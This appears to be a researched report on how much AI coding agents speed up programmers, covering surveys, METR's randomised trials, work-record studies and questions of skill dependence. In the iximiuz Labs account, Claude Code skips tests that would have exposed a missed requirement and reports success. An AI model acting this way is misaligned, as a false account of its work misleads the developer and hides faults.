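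The fall is too large to be due to chance. The 2026 survey covered more than 1,100 professionals and some 400 leaders, so the sampling error for the professionals would be about three percentage points. The share of managers can't explain the fall either. The earlier figure comes from Atlassian's *The State of Developer Experience in 2025* (2025), a survey of 3,500 people in six countries, half of them managers. But 70% of those managers said their teams saved more than ten hours a week, so excluding them would hardly have changed the result. Differences in country or recruitment might have some effect, but they could explain the fall only if the two groups were very unlike each other.

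The wording of the question is a more likely explanation for the high figures. In 2025 Atlassian reported the hours developers saved "on manual tasks" across the whole working week. Of the respondents, 46% chose 11 to 20 hours, 22% chose more than 20, and only 1% chose less than four. These savings are remarkably large for March 2025, a month after the release of Claude Code. Atlassian also cites a survey by the research firm IDC in which developers spent 16% of their time writing code, or about six and a half hours of a 40-hour week. Most of the savings would therefore have had to come from other work, such as searching for information and writing documentation.

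Respondents in 2025 may have counted all the manual work AI replaced, without subtracting the time they spent on prompts and corrections. If the 2026 survey asked for the net saving, the share would have fallen even if nothing else had changed. Inside IT does not quote the 2026 question, but Atlassian did change its question between 2024 and 2025. In 2024 it asked how much AI improved productivity, on a scale from "not at all" to "extremely".

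Atlassian attributes the fall to friction elsewhere in the work. Inside IT reports that 87% of the professionals agreed that AI helped them write and deliver code faster, but 72% agreed that the development process had more friction than before AI. About 65% reported extra work reviewing AI-generated code, 51% lost time searching for information and 50% lost it in meetings. Developers were already complaining about searching and meetings. In the 2025 survey, half lost more than ten hours a week to inefficiencies, and finding information topped the list. Extra reviewing explains the fall better, because agents produce far more code to review than completion tools did.

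Programmers may also have stopped thinking of the time as saved. The programmer with the dashboard worked 40 hours with or without the agent, and could reasonably answer that it saved no hours. As people fill the spare time with new work, reported hours saved can fall while output grows.

DX's *AI in engineering*, from a company that sells tools for measuring developers' productivity, reports from another series of surveys that developers were saving more time with AI every quarter. This suggests that the fall in Atlassian's figures was not a real collapse. Most of it probably reflects a change in the question or in what people count as a saving, and the burden of reviewing probably explains some of the rest.

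### Asking a model how long the work would have taken

Such estimates can also be based on session records instead of memory. Amy Deng at METR used 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of METR's technical staff in January 2026. GPT-4o summarised the agent's actions and kept the code changes. GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to produce the successful results by hand. Deng instructed GPT-5 to allow no time for failed attempts, abandoned work or setting up the agent.

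Deng estimated the time each person spent by counting the ten-minute periods in which they typed at least one message. This leaves out time they spent reading code without typing, but counts a full ten minutes for a single short message, so the estimate could be too high or too low. The work would have taken between about 1.5 and 13 times as long by hand, depending on the person.

Staff made 34 time estimates of their own to check the model's. The model's estimates were within a factor of two to three of theirs on average, and were usually longer. Someone with an estimated 13-fold speedup is surely faster on these tasks even with an error of that size, but the error is larger than the whole effect for someone with a 1.5-fold speedup. Several staff members also estimated their own speedup at the end of the day, and all their estimates were lower than the figures from the transcripts.

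Even perfect estimates of time saved would not show how much more value the staff produced, because they would have skipped some of the work without AI. Deng's check included eight pull requests by one staff member, who would not have done three and a half of them without AI. These made up about 47% of the hours that small sample was estimated to take by hand. The transcripts also leave out work done without Claude Code. If someone spends four hours coding at four times the usual speed and four hours in meetings, the day's work would have taken 20 hours without AI, so the overall gain is 2.5 times. Deng therefore treats the figures as a soft upper limit on how much more productive the staff became.

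The person with the highest figure ran at least 2.3 main agents at once on average, compared with 1.05 to 1.5 for the others. Running agents in parallel may be an advantage that doesn't show up in studies of one task at a time, but the extra agents may also be doing less valuable work.

Epoch AI, a research group, adapted the method to the public code of Codex, looking at 41 contributors with permission to change the code directly. Three models estimated how long one engineer would have needed to write each merged pull request by hand, and Epoch used the median estimate. It then added up the hours for each contributor on each working day, where a total above 24 would be impossible to reach by hand.

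| Quarter | Working days in the data | Days above 24 hours of estimated hand work |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 (partial) | 101 | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 0.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 578 | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 (partial) | 844 | 8.2% |

Epoch mainly compares 2% with a later 8%, but the 2% comes from just two days. The rise from about 1% in late 2025 to 5% and then 8% in 2026 is clearer, and it follows the improvement in models in November 2025.

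The rise is easier to trust than the level. The models agreed closely on which pull requests were bigger, but for the median pull request the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch had no human estimates to compare them with, and METR's check does not apply to them because METR's model read whole transcripts, while Epoch's models saw only the code changes and their descriptions. If the estimates are double the true values, the true share of days above 24 hours is the share Epoch estimated to be above 48 hours. Because the same models judged every quarter, much of this error should cancel out in comparisons between quarters. It would not cancel out if agents increasingly write code that looks like more work than the task required.

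Epoch also presents its figures as an upper limit on time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently. The engineers work on a coding agent for the company that sells it, so they probably use it more, and more skilfully, than most programmers do.

### Anthropic's own engineers

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. On average, they reported using Claude in 59% of their work and being 50% more productive. They estimated that the figures a year earlier were 28% and 20%. More than half could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work, so the gain came mostly from working with the agent and supervising it.

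Anthropic sells the product its employees were assessing, and it recruited them through internal channels and direct outreach. Some may have hesitated to tell their employer that Claude was little help. Anthropic acknowledges that they also had early access to new models. It points out that merged pull requests per engineer per day rose by 67% when its engineering organisation adopted Claude Code. That figure doesn't depend on anyone's memory, but it doesn't reflect the size or worth of the pull requests.

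Across almost all types of task, respondents reported spending somewhat less time and producing considerably more. They estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have been done otherwise. Since they used Claude in 59% of their work, about a sixth of all their work may have been extra. This included useful but tedious work, such as tests and documentation, and nice-to-have projects, such as interactive dashboards. The survey did not measure how much the extra work was worth, so the 50% gain could combine a large increase in output with a smaller increase in value.

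### Neglected projects, unfamiliar languages and less drudgery

Individual accounts describe benefits that hours and ratios don't capture. The developer behind iximiuz Labs, a site with technical tutorials and practice environments, had wanted to give its authors profile pages since the site began in 2023. The job never seemed worth the time until early 2026, when it took two working days with Claude Code instead of an estimated week or more by hand. In one month the developer, who has over 15 years of professional experience, added at least 50,000 lines to a program of about 100,000, most of them AI-generated. The developer also found that tests and cleanups that had once seemed like too much work now took little effort.

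Many of the neglected jobs are small. Engineers at Anthropic described fixing "papercuts", minor annoyances such as badly organised code that had never seemed urgent. Such fixes made up 8.6% of Claude Code tasks in the company's usage data. One researcher ran many copies of Claude at once to test different approaches to a problem, which would have been too much work to do by hand. Exploration like this can be valuable even if most of the attempts fail, but measuring speed doesn't capture that value.

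Agents also help people work outside their specialism. One Anthropic engineer began by having Claude write code in SQL, a database query language they didn't know, while still writing Python, which they knew, by hand. Another, who normally wrote server-side code, built a complex user interface that surprised the company's designers ("wait, you did this?"). The engineer said they could not have done it alone, and certainly not on time. A speed ratio doesn't describe this case well, because the time without AI would include learning a new field. But people working in an unfamiliar area are less able to notice the agent's mistakes.

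Some say AI helps them take on tasks they would otherwise avoid or quickly abandon. One Anthropic employee said that Claude helped them "persist on tasks that I previously would've given up on immediately". In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant in METR's 2025 trial describes holding back tasks that felt too daunting without AI, because the trial might have required doing them by hand.

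Other people are glad to escape dull work. Anthropic's respondents said they would not have enjoyed 44% of the work they did with Claude. The developer at iximiuz Labs spent a full day redesigning one catalogue page with the agent, which then adapted five similar pages in half an hour. Doing those five by hand would have taken another day of what the developer called dull work. A programmer who hates a task may prefer to give it to an agent even if it takes just as long. The programmer gains from this, though their employer may not see the gain in the results.

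### Where agents disappointed

Some of Anthropic's respondents spent much more time on tasks when they used Claude. They had to clean up its code, which one respondent said happened "when I vibe code myself into a corner", and work out what code they hadn't written did. Others said that explaining everything they knew about their team's code to Claude would take longer than making the change themselves. A security engineer called one of Claude's proposals "really smart in the dangerous way", meaning that only an experienced person would have seen the problem.

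Claude Code's first version of the profile pages at iximiuz Labs ran to about 2,000 lines and mostly worked, but the developer found a dozen faults, including one that would have let an attacker run code in visitors' browsers. The developer had explicitly asked for authors' names to be unique, but the agent failed to ensure this, skipped the tests that would have revealed the problem, and reported success. The developer then listed many corrections in a single prompt, which fixed almost nothing. Discarding the changes and going through the problems one at a time worked well.

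The same developer's worst day came from a task that should have suited an agent. The site needed to store encrypted files with Google's cloud service as well as its existing supplier, and a thorough set of tests could show whether the new code worked. Claude Code and Codex both failed after hours of trying, and ChatGPT wrongly confirmed that the encryption was impossible. The next day the developer asked Claude Code for a version without encryption, got one that worked, and then asked it to add the encryption, which took only a few small changes.

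The developer estimates having wasted a full day on a job that someone who already knew Google's system could have finished with an agent in under an hour. The developer also estimates that writing the code entirely by hand would have taken a week.

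## What trials and work records show

Some researchers observe programmers working both with and without AI, so they don't have to rely on guesses about how long a task would have taken by hand. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign which tasks programmers do with AI and which they do without it. Studies of work records compare people or projects that took up an AI tool with similar ones that did not. Neither method has the same person do the same task twice, so the accuracy of the result depends on how similar the compared tasks, people or projects are.

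### METR's trial of early 2025

In the best-known trial, developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran the trial for METR between February and June 2025, with 16 developers and 246 tasks, and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. METR (2026) gives the confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, as 2% to 39% longer.

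On average, these developers had worked on their projects for five years and made 1,500 commits, and the average project had over a million lines of code. Each developer listed jobs the project needed, such as bug fixes, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for that job. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and they mostly chose Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported their hours, including time spent on changes after a colleague's review.

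The result is the change in completion time, calculated as the average time with AI divided by the average without it, minus one. A job that takes 100 minutes without AI would take 119 with it, so the developer works at about 0.84 times the usual speed (1/1.19). Because developers listed the jobs before the coin flip, they could not make AI look better by splitting one job into three or writing more code than a job needed. The researchers also used the forecasts to adjust for difficulty, in case one side got more of the hard jobs by chance.

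The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%, which was 39 percentage points away from the measurement. Outside experts did no better, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine learning specialists 38%.

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown, such as the projects' high quality standards and the developers' limited practice with the tools. They found evidence for five and against six, and could not settle the other nine. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. Robbes and colleagues note that the developers accepted only 44% of the code the AI generated, so they must have spent time requesting and reading a lot of code they then threw away.

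The trial is now mainly of historical interest. Its sample was small, and METR, which ran it, warned that the result might not hold in other settings or with later models. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that citing the result even three months later would be a mistake. Few programmers were handing whole tasks to agents when the trial began, the same month Claude Code came out.

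### The follow-up trial

METR started a second trial in August 2025, as more open-source developers were starting to use agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The data cover 57 developers and more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. As in the first trial, developers described each task before METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for it.

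| Group | Change in completion time | Confidence interval | Speed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 times |
| Follow-up, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 times |
| Follow-up, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 times |

For the returning developers, a job that took 100 minutes without AI took 82 with it. They were about 1.22 times as fast with AI, so they could do about 22% more of the same work in a day. The interval for their relative speed runs from 0.92 to 1.61, so the data are compatible with anything from a slight slowdown to a large gain. The interval for the new developers also includes no effect.

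The change from +19% to −18% may reflect both better tools and a change in who took part, because the first figure covers all 16 developers and the second only the ten who returned.

### Tasks and people missing from the follow-up

METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than the follow-up suggests, because the people and tasks that AI helps most were often missing from it. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. One developer from the first trial was torn about taking part again, explaining, "I really like using AI!"

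Between 30% and 50% of the developers who took part told METR that they had not submitted certain tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it, explaining: "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed." Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber.

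Withholding jobs from a trial can substantially change the result. Suppose a developer has ten jobs that would each take two hours by hand, and AI cuts the time by 10% on six of them and by 70% on the other four. All ten would take 20 hours by hand and 13.2 with AI, a reduction of 34%. If the developer withholds three of the four jobs where AI helps most, the remaining seven would take 14 hours by hand and 11.4 with AI, a reduction of only 19%. Randomly choosing which of the seven to do with AI would not correct the difference, because the three withheld jobs would still be missing from the trial.

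The first trial had some of this problem too. The participant who wrote about that trial had submitted well-defined tasks and left out large, open-ended new work, which AI might have sped up more.

Lower pay probably made the problem worse. METR paid developers $50 an hour in the follow-up, down from $150, so they were compensated less for the risk of having to do a tedious task by hand. Some were also less likely to finish tasks when they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they abandoned the longest tasks, the remaining ones would make work without AI look faster than it was.

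Task times were hard to measure when developers ran agents in parallel. Some did unrelated work while they waited for an agent, then struggled to say how long the first task had taken. Counting the whole wait would make AI look slow, but counting only active attention could leave out the effort of switching between jobs. METR considers the recorded times unreliable for developers who worked this way. Unlike the missing tasks, this error could bias the results in either direction.

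METR concluded, partly from conversations with participants, that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before. It calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. The missing people and tasks seem to be a minority, which limits the bias. A refusal to work without AI reflects what a developer expects or enjoys, which may not match the time saved. Developers in the first trial expected a large saving and didn't get one.

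The follow-up data give some support to the idea that developers can tell where AI will help. The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated that AI reduced completion time by 6% across the sample. The reduction was 12% for tasks on which developers had predicted saving at least an hour and 5% for the rest. So if developers withheld tasks with large predicted savings, they probably withheld some with large real savings. But the evidence is thin. TFD gives no measure of uncertainty and chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it produced a bigger difference. Only fairly long tasks can have a predicted saving of an hour, so task length could explain some of the difference.

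TFD then made a rough correction for the missing data. It assumes that half the developers and half the tasks are missing, and that AI helps them about as much as it helped the most favourable cases in the sample. The largest estimated reduction in time for any one developer was 25%. The corrected reduction for everyone is about 20%, or 1.25 times the speed. TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favour large gains, but no correction of this kind can account for jobs unlike any in the data, such as those that take two hours with AI and 20 without.

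METR is considering other designs. It could assign each developer to use AI for every task or for none, which would give developers less reason to hold back particular tasks. But those most attached to AI would be even less likely to join, and the trial would need more people to detect the same effect. Shorter, better-paid trials might keep more of these developers, and giving everyone a fixed set of tasks would prevent developers from choosing which tasks to include.

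### Merged pull requests at Microsoft

Work records avoid the problem of refusals because nobody has to give up AI for a study. Murphy-Hill and colleagues used Microsoft's records to estimate that engineers who took up a command-line agent (Claude Code or Copilot CLI) merged 24.0% more pull requests than they otherwise would have, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. These engineers already had Copilot in their editors, so the estimate covers only the agent's additional effect.

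The estimate covers engineers who used one of the two agents between 5 and 11 January 2026 and had regularly merged pull requests before then. The researchers randomly divided engineers who never used either agent into ten comparison groups and calculated each group's average daily output. They fitted a statistical model to the previous 461 days to measure how the adopters' output usually moved with that of the ten groups. They then used the groups' output after the rollout to predict what the adopters would have merged without the agents. The estimated effect is the difference between this prediction and what the adopters actually merged. Holidays and company-wide deadlines mostly cancel out because they affect everyone.

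The gain lasted for the 16 weeks of the study. It was 29.4% in February and 20.0% in March and April, but the intervals overlap so much that the fall may be due to chance.

The adopters chose to use the agents, so something else may explain the increase in their merged pull requests. An engineer about to start a busy period of coding, for example, might have picked up an agent in January and merged more pull requests anyway. To look for hidden differences, the researchers ran the same analysis with a false start date of 6 October 2025. They found a change of −1.1%, well within the range of chance, so adopters probably weren't already pulling ahead in the autumn. The test cannot rule out something else that changed for them in January.

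A second analysis compared each engineer's weeks with one another. Engineers merged 15.0% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they used none, and 50.1% more when they used one on five or more days. This comparison accounts for lasting differences between people, such as skill, but not for differences between one person's weeks. An engineer who spends a week on leave or in meetings uses no agent and merges little, so the 50.1% figure is probably too high an estimate of what the agent contributed.

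The same method yielded an estimate of 24.9% more pull requests in weeks when engineers used Copilot CLI at all, compared with 11.4% more for Claude Code. This is weak evidence about which agent is better, because Microsoft owns the company that makes Copilot CLI. Microsoft had also given Claude Code to particular divisions and individuals, whose work may have differed from that of other engineers.

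Task substitution affects this measure too. The researchers surveyed attendees of an internal training event, and some said they now took on work they would previously have skipped. One split a huge test project into five files. The researchers also acknowledge that counting merged pull requests favors small, frequent changes and that they may have missed drawbacks such as more complicated code.

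### Cursor in open-source projects

An earlier study of open-source projects, *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), did measure those costs, and found that the gain in speed did not last. The researchers identified 806 GitHub repositories that had adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. They dated each adoption by the first commit of a Cursor configuration file, and matched the adopters with 1,380 similar repositories that had no such file.

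The researchers compared how much each group changed. If adopters went from 1,000 new lines a month to 1,500 while similar projects went from 1,000 to 1,200, the estimated effect of Cursor would be 300 lines a month. This estimate is valid only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without Cursor. Their trends were similar before adoption, which makes that assumption more plausible.

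In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they would have otherwise. The gain had disappeared after two months. Over the whole period, lines added rose by about 29% on average, while the number of commits hardly changed.

The effects on quality lasted longer. Warnings from SonarQube, a program that checks code without running it for possible bugs, security holes and maintenance problems, rose by 30%. Code complexity, a measure of how hard the code is to follow, rose by 42%. Larger programs have more of both, and once the researchers accounted for size and other changes in the projects, Cursor had no clear effect on warnings. Complexity was still about 9% higher, which suggests that the AI produced more code and that the code was more convoluted.

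He and colleagues also found that projects tended to slow down after warnings and complexity had built up. That buildup can explain only part of the slowdown, because they estimate that complexity would have to increase about threefold to cancel out Cursor's benefit. Many developers may have stopped using the tool once the novelty wore off. Projects continued to produce more code in months when developers were still editing their Cursor configuration.

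Murphy-Hill and colleagues think the difference between these findings and Microsoft's is real, and suggest two reasons: agents had improved by 2026, and the average across projects may have fallen as less enthusiastic users joined. The setting probably matters too, since the median repository in the Cursor study had three contributors, who could drop the tool whenever they liked, while a large company can require careful review and encourage people to continue. Without code-quality data from Microsoft, it is unclear whether its engineers avoided the build-up of complexity or had not yet felt its effects after 16 weeks.

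### More commits and more languages

Developers on GitHub also became more active when they began using Claude Code. *Coding Beyond Your Training* (Quispe, 2026) followed 5,838 developers for 28 months. It counted developers as adopters from their first commit that listed Claude as a co-author and compared them with developers who had not yet adopted Claude Code. Adoption was associated with 41 more commits a month, contributions to 1.5 more repositories and the use of 0.83 more programming languages.

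The increase in languages fits the accounts of engineers who use agents to work outside their specialism. The number of languages a developer had ever used rose by 0.51 on average. This effect was larger the longer they had been using Claude Code, a pattern that brief experimentation would not produce.

Whether Claude Code caused the change is less clear. A developer who starts a new project may turn to an agent and an unfamiliar language at the same time, and would have made more commits in any case. Quispe accepts that the data do not support a strict causal claim. Developers can also use a language without knowing it when the agent writes the code. In the user study *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), agents helped people complete their first task but harmed their understanding of the code.

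### How the measures differ

Each study counts something different, and most of the counts can rise without any increase in useful work.

| Measure | Study | What could raise it without more useful work |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on tasks listed in advance | Becker and colleagues; METR | Lower quality, or leaving the hardest tasks unfinished |
| Merged pull requests | Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Splitting one change into several |
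| Lines added | He and colleagues | Wordier or duplicated code |
| Commits | Quispe | An agent that saves its work more often |

Line counts are an especially doubtful measure of how much work agents do. The larger commits that Robbes and colleagues found could mean that agents do more in each step or that they use more code to do the same thing.

In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) reviewed 45 papers on AI coding assistants and counted 187 different measures of productivity or related concepts. Even "task completion time" covered stopwatch readings, percentage estimates, interview answers and ratings on a scale. Therefore, even when two studies both report time savings, the sizes of those savings may not be comparable.

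The choice of measure also affects how good AI looks. Of the results based on people's perceptions, 71% were positive and 7% negative. For objective measures such as recorded times and commit counts, the shares were 55% and 14%. Respondents' optimism could explain the difference, and so could the wording of surveys. Someone who disagrees with the statement "My productivity is improved using the AI tool" may mean that it made no difference or that it made things worse. Wittig and colleagues often took several results from one paper, so the percentages summarize the literature and don't estimate the chance that AI will help a particular team.

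*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combines the results of 14 productivity studies published between 2022 and 2025 by putting them on a common scale, Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between the averages with and without AI, divided by the typical spread of the results, with a small correction for sample size. The combined effect was 0.33, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.58. If results follow a bell curve, the average programmer with AI would do better than about 63% of those without it.

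The time saved at a given *g* depends on the standard deviation of task times, a measure of how much they vary. Suppose a task takes ten hours on average without AI. If the standard deviation is five hours, a *g* of 0.33 is a saving of 1.65 hours, or about 17%. If it is two hours, the same *g* is a saving of 0.66 hours, or about 7%.

Where the study took place made a large difference.

| Setting | Studies | Effect (*g*) | Clearly different from zero? |
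|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 7 | 0.73 | Yes |
| Companies | 3 | 0.19 | No |
| Open source | 4 | 0.01 | No |

Laboratory tasks suit AI better than ordinary work does because they are usually short and clearly defined, and participants don't have to learn a large existing program. But there were only three or four studies in the other settings, so the lack of a clear effect there is weak evidence that AI had none.

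Maier and colleagues also found that the combined effect stayed about the same as they added newer studies, and they suggest that better models may not be the main source of productivity gains. Their data are weak evidence about the agents of 2026, because six of the 14 studies tested GitHub Copilot and only two tested Cursor. The method also keeps every older study in the average, so a sudden improvement in the latest tools would hardly show at first.

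### Why faster coding need not mean faster delivery

Even a reliable measure of coding speed is a poor guide to how soon customers get the software. Someone first has to decide what to build, and the finished code goes through review, testing and approval. Dubach (2026) puts writing code at 25% to 35% of the whole process.

If coding takes 30 days of a 100-day project, an agent that doubles the speed of coding cuts the project to 85 days, a reduction of 15%. Tripling the speed would cut it to 80 days, and even instant coding would leave 70. In general, if coding takes a share *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times as fast, the project takes 1 − *p* + *p*/*s* of its original time. This is Amdahl's law, which engineers first used to calculate how much faster a computer program runs when only part of it speeds up.

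The calculation assumes that the other 70 days of work stay the same. An agent that also writes tests and traces faults would reduce that time, but more code can mean more reviewing. If review takes 15 of the 70 days and grows by half, the project takes 92.5 days and half the saving is lost.

There is some evidence that AI shifts work from writing code to checking it. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed professional engineers in October 2024 and April 2025, and 95 answered both times. Of the participants, 82% said they spent less time writing code when they used AI. The balance shifted somewhat towards reviewing and other checks, and towards "supervisory engineering work", the researchers' term for directing the AI, judging its output and correcting it. Participants felt more productive, but concentration and mental effort got worse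 for some. These are perceptions, mostly from before agents were common, and the study had no comparison group without AI.

Approvals limited delivery speed in a project at Itaú Unibanco, a large Brazilian bank. *One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) describes how one experienced engineer with four AI agents built a digital signature system in August and September 2025. Work completed per hour rose more than fivefold between the first three-week stage and the third. Yet the average time a piece of work took to get through the process was 15 days in the first stage, 20 in the second and 18 in the third. Vilas Boas and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to fixed testing periods, accessibility checks and waiting for other teams.

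The whole project still finished in half the planned time. The engineer could work on several pieces at once, so more of them went through the checks in parallel, though each took as long as before. Faster coding can therefore shorten a large project without speeding up an individual urgent fix. The fivefold rise exaggerates the effect of AI, because the first stage was mostly preparation and the later work scored higher on the bank's scale. The planned time was for a team of four, and nobody repeated the project without agents for comparison.

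Larger samples also suggest that extra code can get stuck before release. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) reports on a study of more than 700 software firms in which agents significantly increased how much code developers produced, but not how much software the companies shipped. Hale (2026), in *AI agents are great at writing new code*, points to human review as the next bottleneck. This doesn't contradict Microsoft's finding, because a merged pull request has passed review but may still be waiting for release.

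### AI progress at Anthropic

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an outside assessment by METR of how much AI speeds up work at Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration.

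This figure does not measure how much faster Anthropic's programmers work. Progress in AI also depends on research ideas and computing power for experiments, so engineers could write code several times faster while models improved at the old rate. The estimate is also hard to check. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster.

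## What it means to depend on a coding agent

People who say that programmers depend on coding agents can mean at least four things. A programmer may prefer not to work without the agent. They may have lost the skill to do by hand something they used to do. They may not understand the code they are responsible for, however skilled they are. Or they may have taken on more code than they could maintain by hand.

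A programmer can be in one of these conditions without the others, and the remedies differ. Practice can restore a skill, but a programmer doesn't learn how a particular program works that way. Neither practice nor explanation helps a team that has more code than it can handle in its working hours. Reliance on one supplier is a separate problem that can accompany any of the four.

### Taking the agent away for an hour, a week and a year

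Nobody seems to have withdrawn agents from programmers for a year to see what happens, but the definitions imply different results.

| Condition | After an hour | After a week | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers not to work without the agent | The programmer waits, or works by hand and grumbles | Sound work, but less of it | Still sound work, unless the programmer has left for a job with agents |
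| Has lost a skill | Little, if the hard part can wait | Slow work, with mistakes the programmer would not once have made | Either practice has restored the skill or the loss was lasting |
| Does not understand the code | Nothing, unless something breaks | Long spells of reading before each change | A fair understanding of the parts that needed changes |
| Has too much code to maintain by hand | Nothing | A growing list of repairs | Abandoned features, unrepaired faults or new staff |

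Having too much code is the only one of these conditions that better programmers could not fix. Suppose four programmers have 640 working hours a month between them, and each feature of their product takes two hours a month to maintain by hand, or half an hour with an agent. Before they had agents, they maintained 200 features in 400 hours a month. With agents, they maintain 800 in the same time. If they lose the agents, those 800 features will take 1,600 hours a month, the full time of ten programmers, even if all four are as skilled as ever and understand every line.

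Outages often last only about an hour, so they provide little evidence of whether programmers can still work without an agent. A programmer who goes for a walk during one may be unable to write the code by hand, or may just feel that doing so is a waste of time.

### A senior who can code by hand and a junior who never learned

By these definitions, a senior programmer who can write code by hand but finds it a waste of time has a preference and has not lost a skill. In a week without the agent, the programmer would write less code, but of the usual quality. The programmer may still not understand what the agent wrote last month, or may have taken on too many projects, but disliking manual work isn't evidence of either.

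The senior programmer could also be wrong about still being able to work without an agent. Developers in METR's first trial badly misjudged how AI affected their speed, so a belief about one's own unaided ability is worth testing. Becker and colleagues point out that if this ability fades, AI will look more useful than it is. Suppose a task takes 100 minutes by hand and 80 with an agent, a saving of 20%. If the programmer's skills fade and the task now takes 120 minutes by hand, the saving rises to 33% even though the agent is no better.

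The definition of a lost skill doesn't fit a junior who has always used agents and never developed the skill. A newsletter from SigNoz, which sells monitoring software, calls this "never-skilling", as distinct from "deskilling". The definition should cover both. During a year without the agent, a senior who had lost the skill would probably relearn it quickly, while the junior would be learning it for the first time and might need a teacher.

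If many junior developers depend on coding agents, there could be fewer experienced engineers to teach later ones. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), a study of how developers discuss AI-assisted work, quotes a Hacker News commenter who asks, "how are we going to get new experienced engineers?" The commenter calls the problem a "Catch-22" because using AI well takes an experienced engineer, but engineers used to gain experience by doing the work that AI now does.

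### How much programmers mind working without AI

Evidence that people prefer to work with AI is easy to find. Some developers refused to join METR's follow-up trial. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes early pilots in which some paid online participants were forbidden to use AI. In the first pilot, 35% of those participants used it anyway, and about 25% did so in the second, after stricter warnings. They may have wanted to finish quickly and collect their pay, which would show that they preferred to use the tool but not that they couldn't do the work without it.

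The professionals Vella and Blincoe surveyed in April 2025 varied widely in how disappointed they would be to lose their AI tools. Those who expected to be more disappointed tended to report larger productivity gains, and people whose main worry was becoming dependent on the tools reported the largest gains. So people's reluctance to lose the tools probably reflects, at least partly, a benefit they think they get, and they can worry about dependence without using AI less.

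Italy's block on ChatGPT, which lasted about four weeks in spring 2023, was close to a removal test. In a study of 36,000 GitHub users by Kreitmeir and Raschky, summarised in the review *AI and jobs* (2025), less experienced programmers worked faster and wrote better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became slightly slower at routine tasks. *Beyond Code* (2025) reports no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of output after the ban, but a fall in the number of issues (bug reports and requests) that developers closed.

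These results are weak evidence of how losing an agent would affect programmers now. ChatGPT had been available for only four months, and programmers still had to copy its code into their files themselves. They'd had little time to forget how to program or to build up more code than they could maintain.

### Learning an unfamiliar library

Shen and Tamkin ran their main trial at Anthropic to find out whether programmers learn less when AI helps them. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for writing programs that do several things at once. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant in a chat panel. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, had access to their code and could produce a full solution on request. Everyone could search the web.

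Participants had up to 35 minutes for two short tasks, such as writing a timer that printed every passing second while other parts of the program ran. They then took a quiz on Trio without using AI. Anthropic gives the average scores as 50% for those who had used AI on the tasks and 67% for those who hadn't. That is a gap of 17 percentage points, but in the paper it is 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, so the exact size is unclear. If AI made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance only about one time in a hundred.

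The AI group took about 23 minutes and the other group about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

The gap in scores was largest on debugging questions, which asked participants to find and explain errors. Participants without AI had more practice at this because they ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group. Many of their errors came from misusing Trio, and they had to learn how it worked to fix them.

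Scores in the AI group varied widely with how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted participants into six styles of use.

| Style of use | People | Average time | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
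| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had AI write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had AI find errors or check the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

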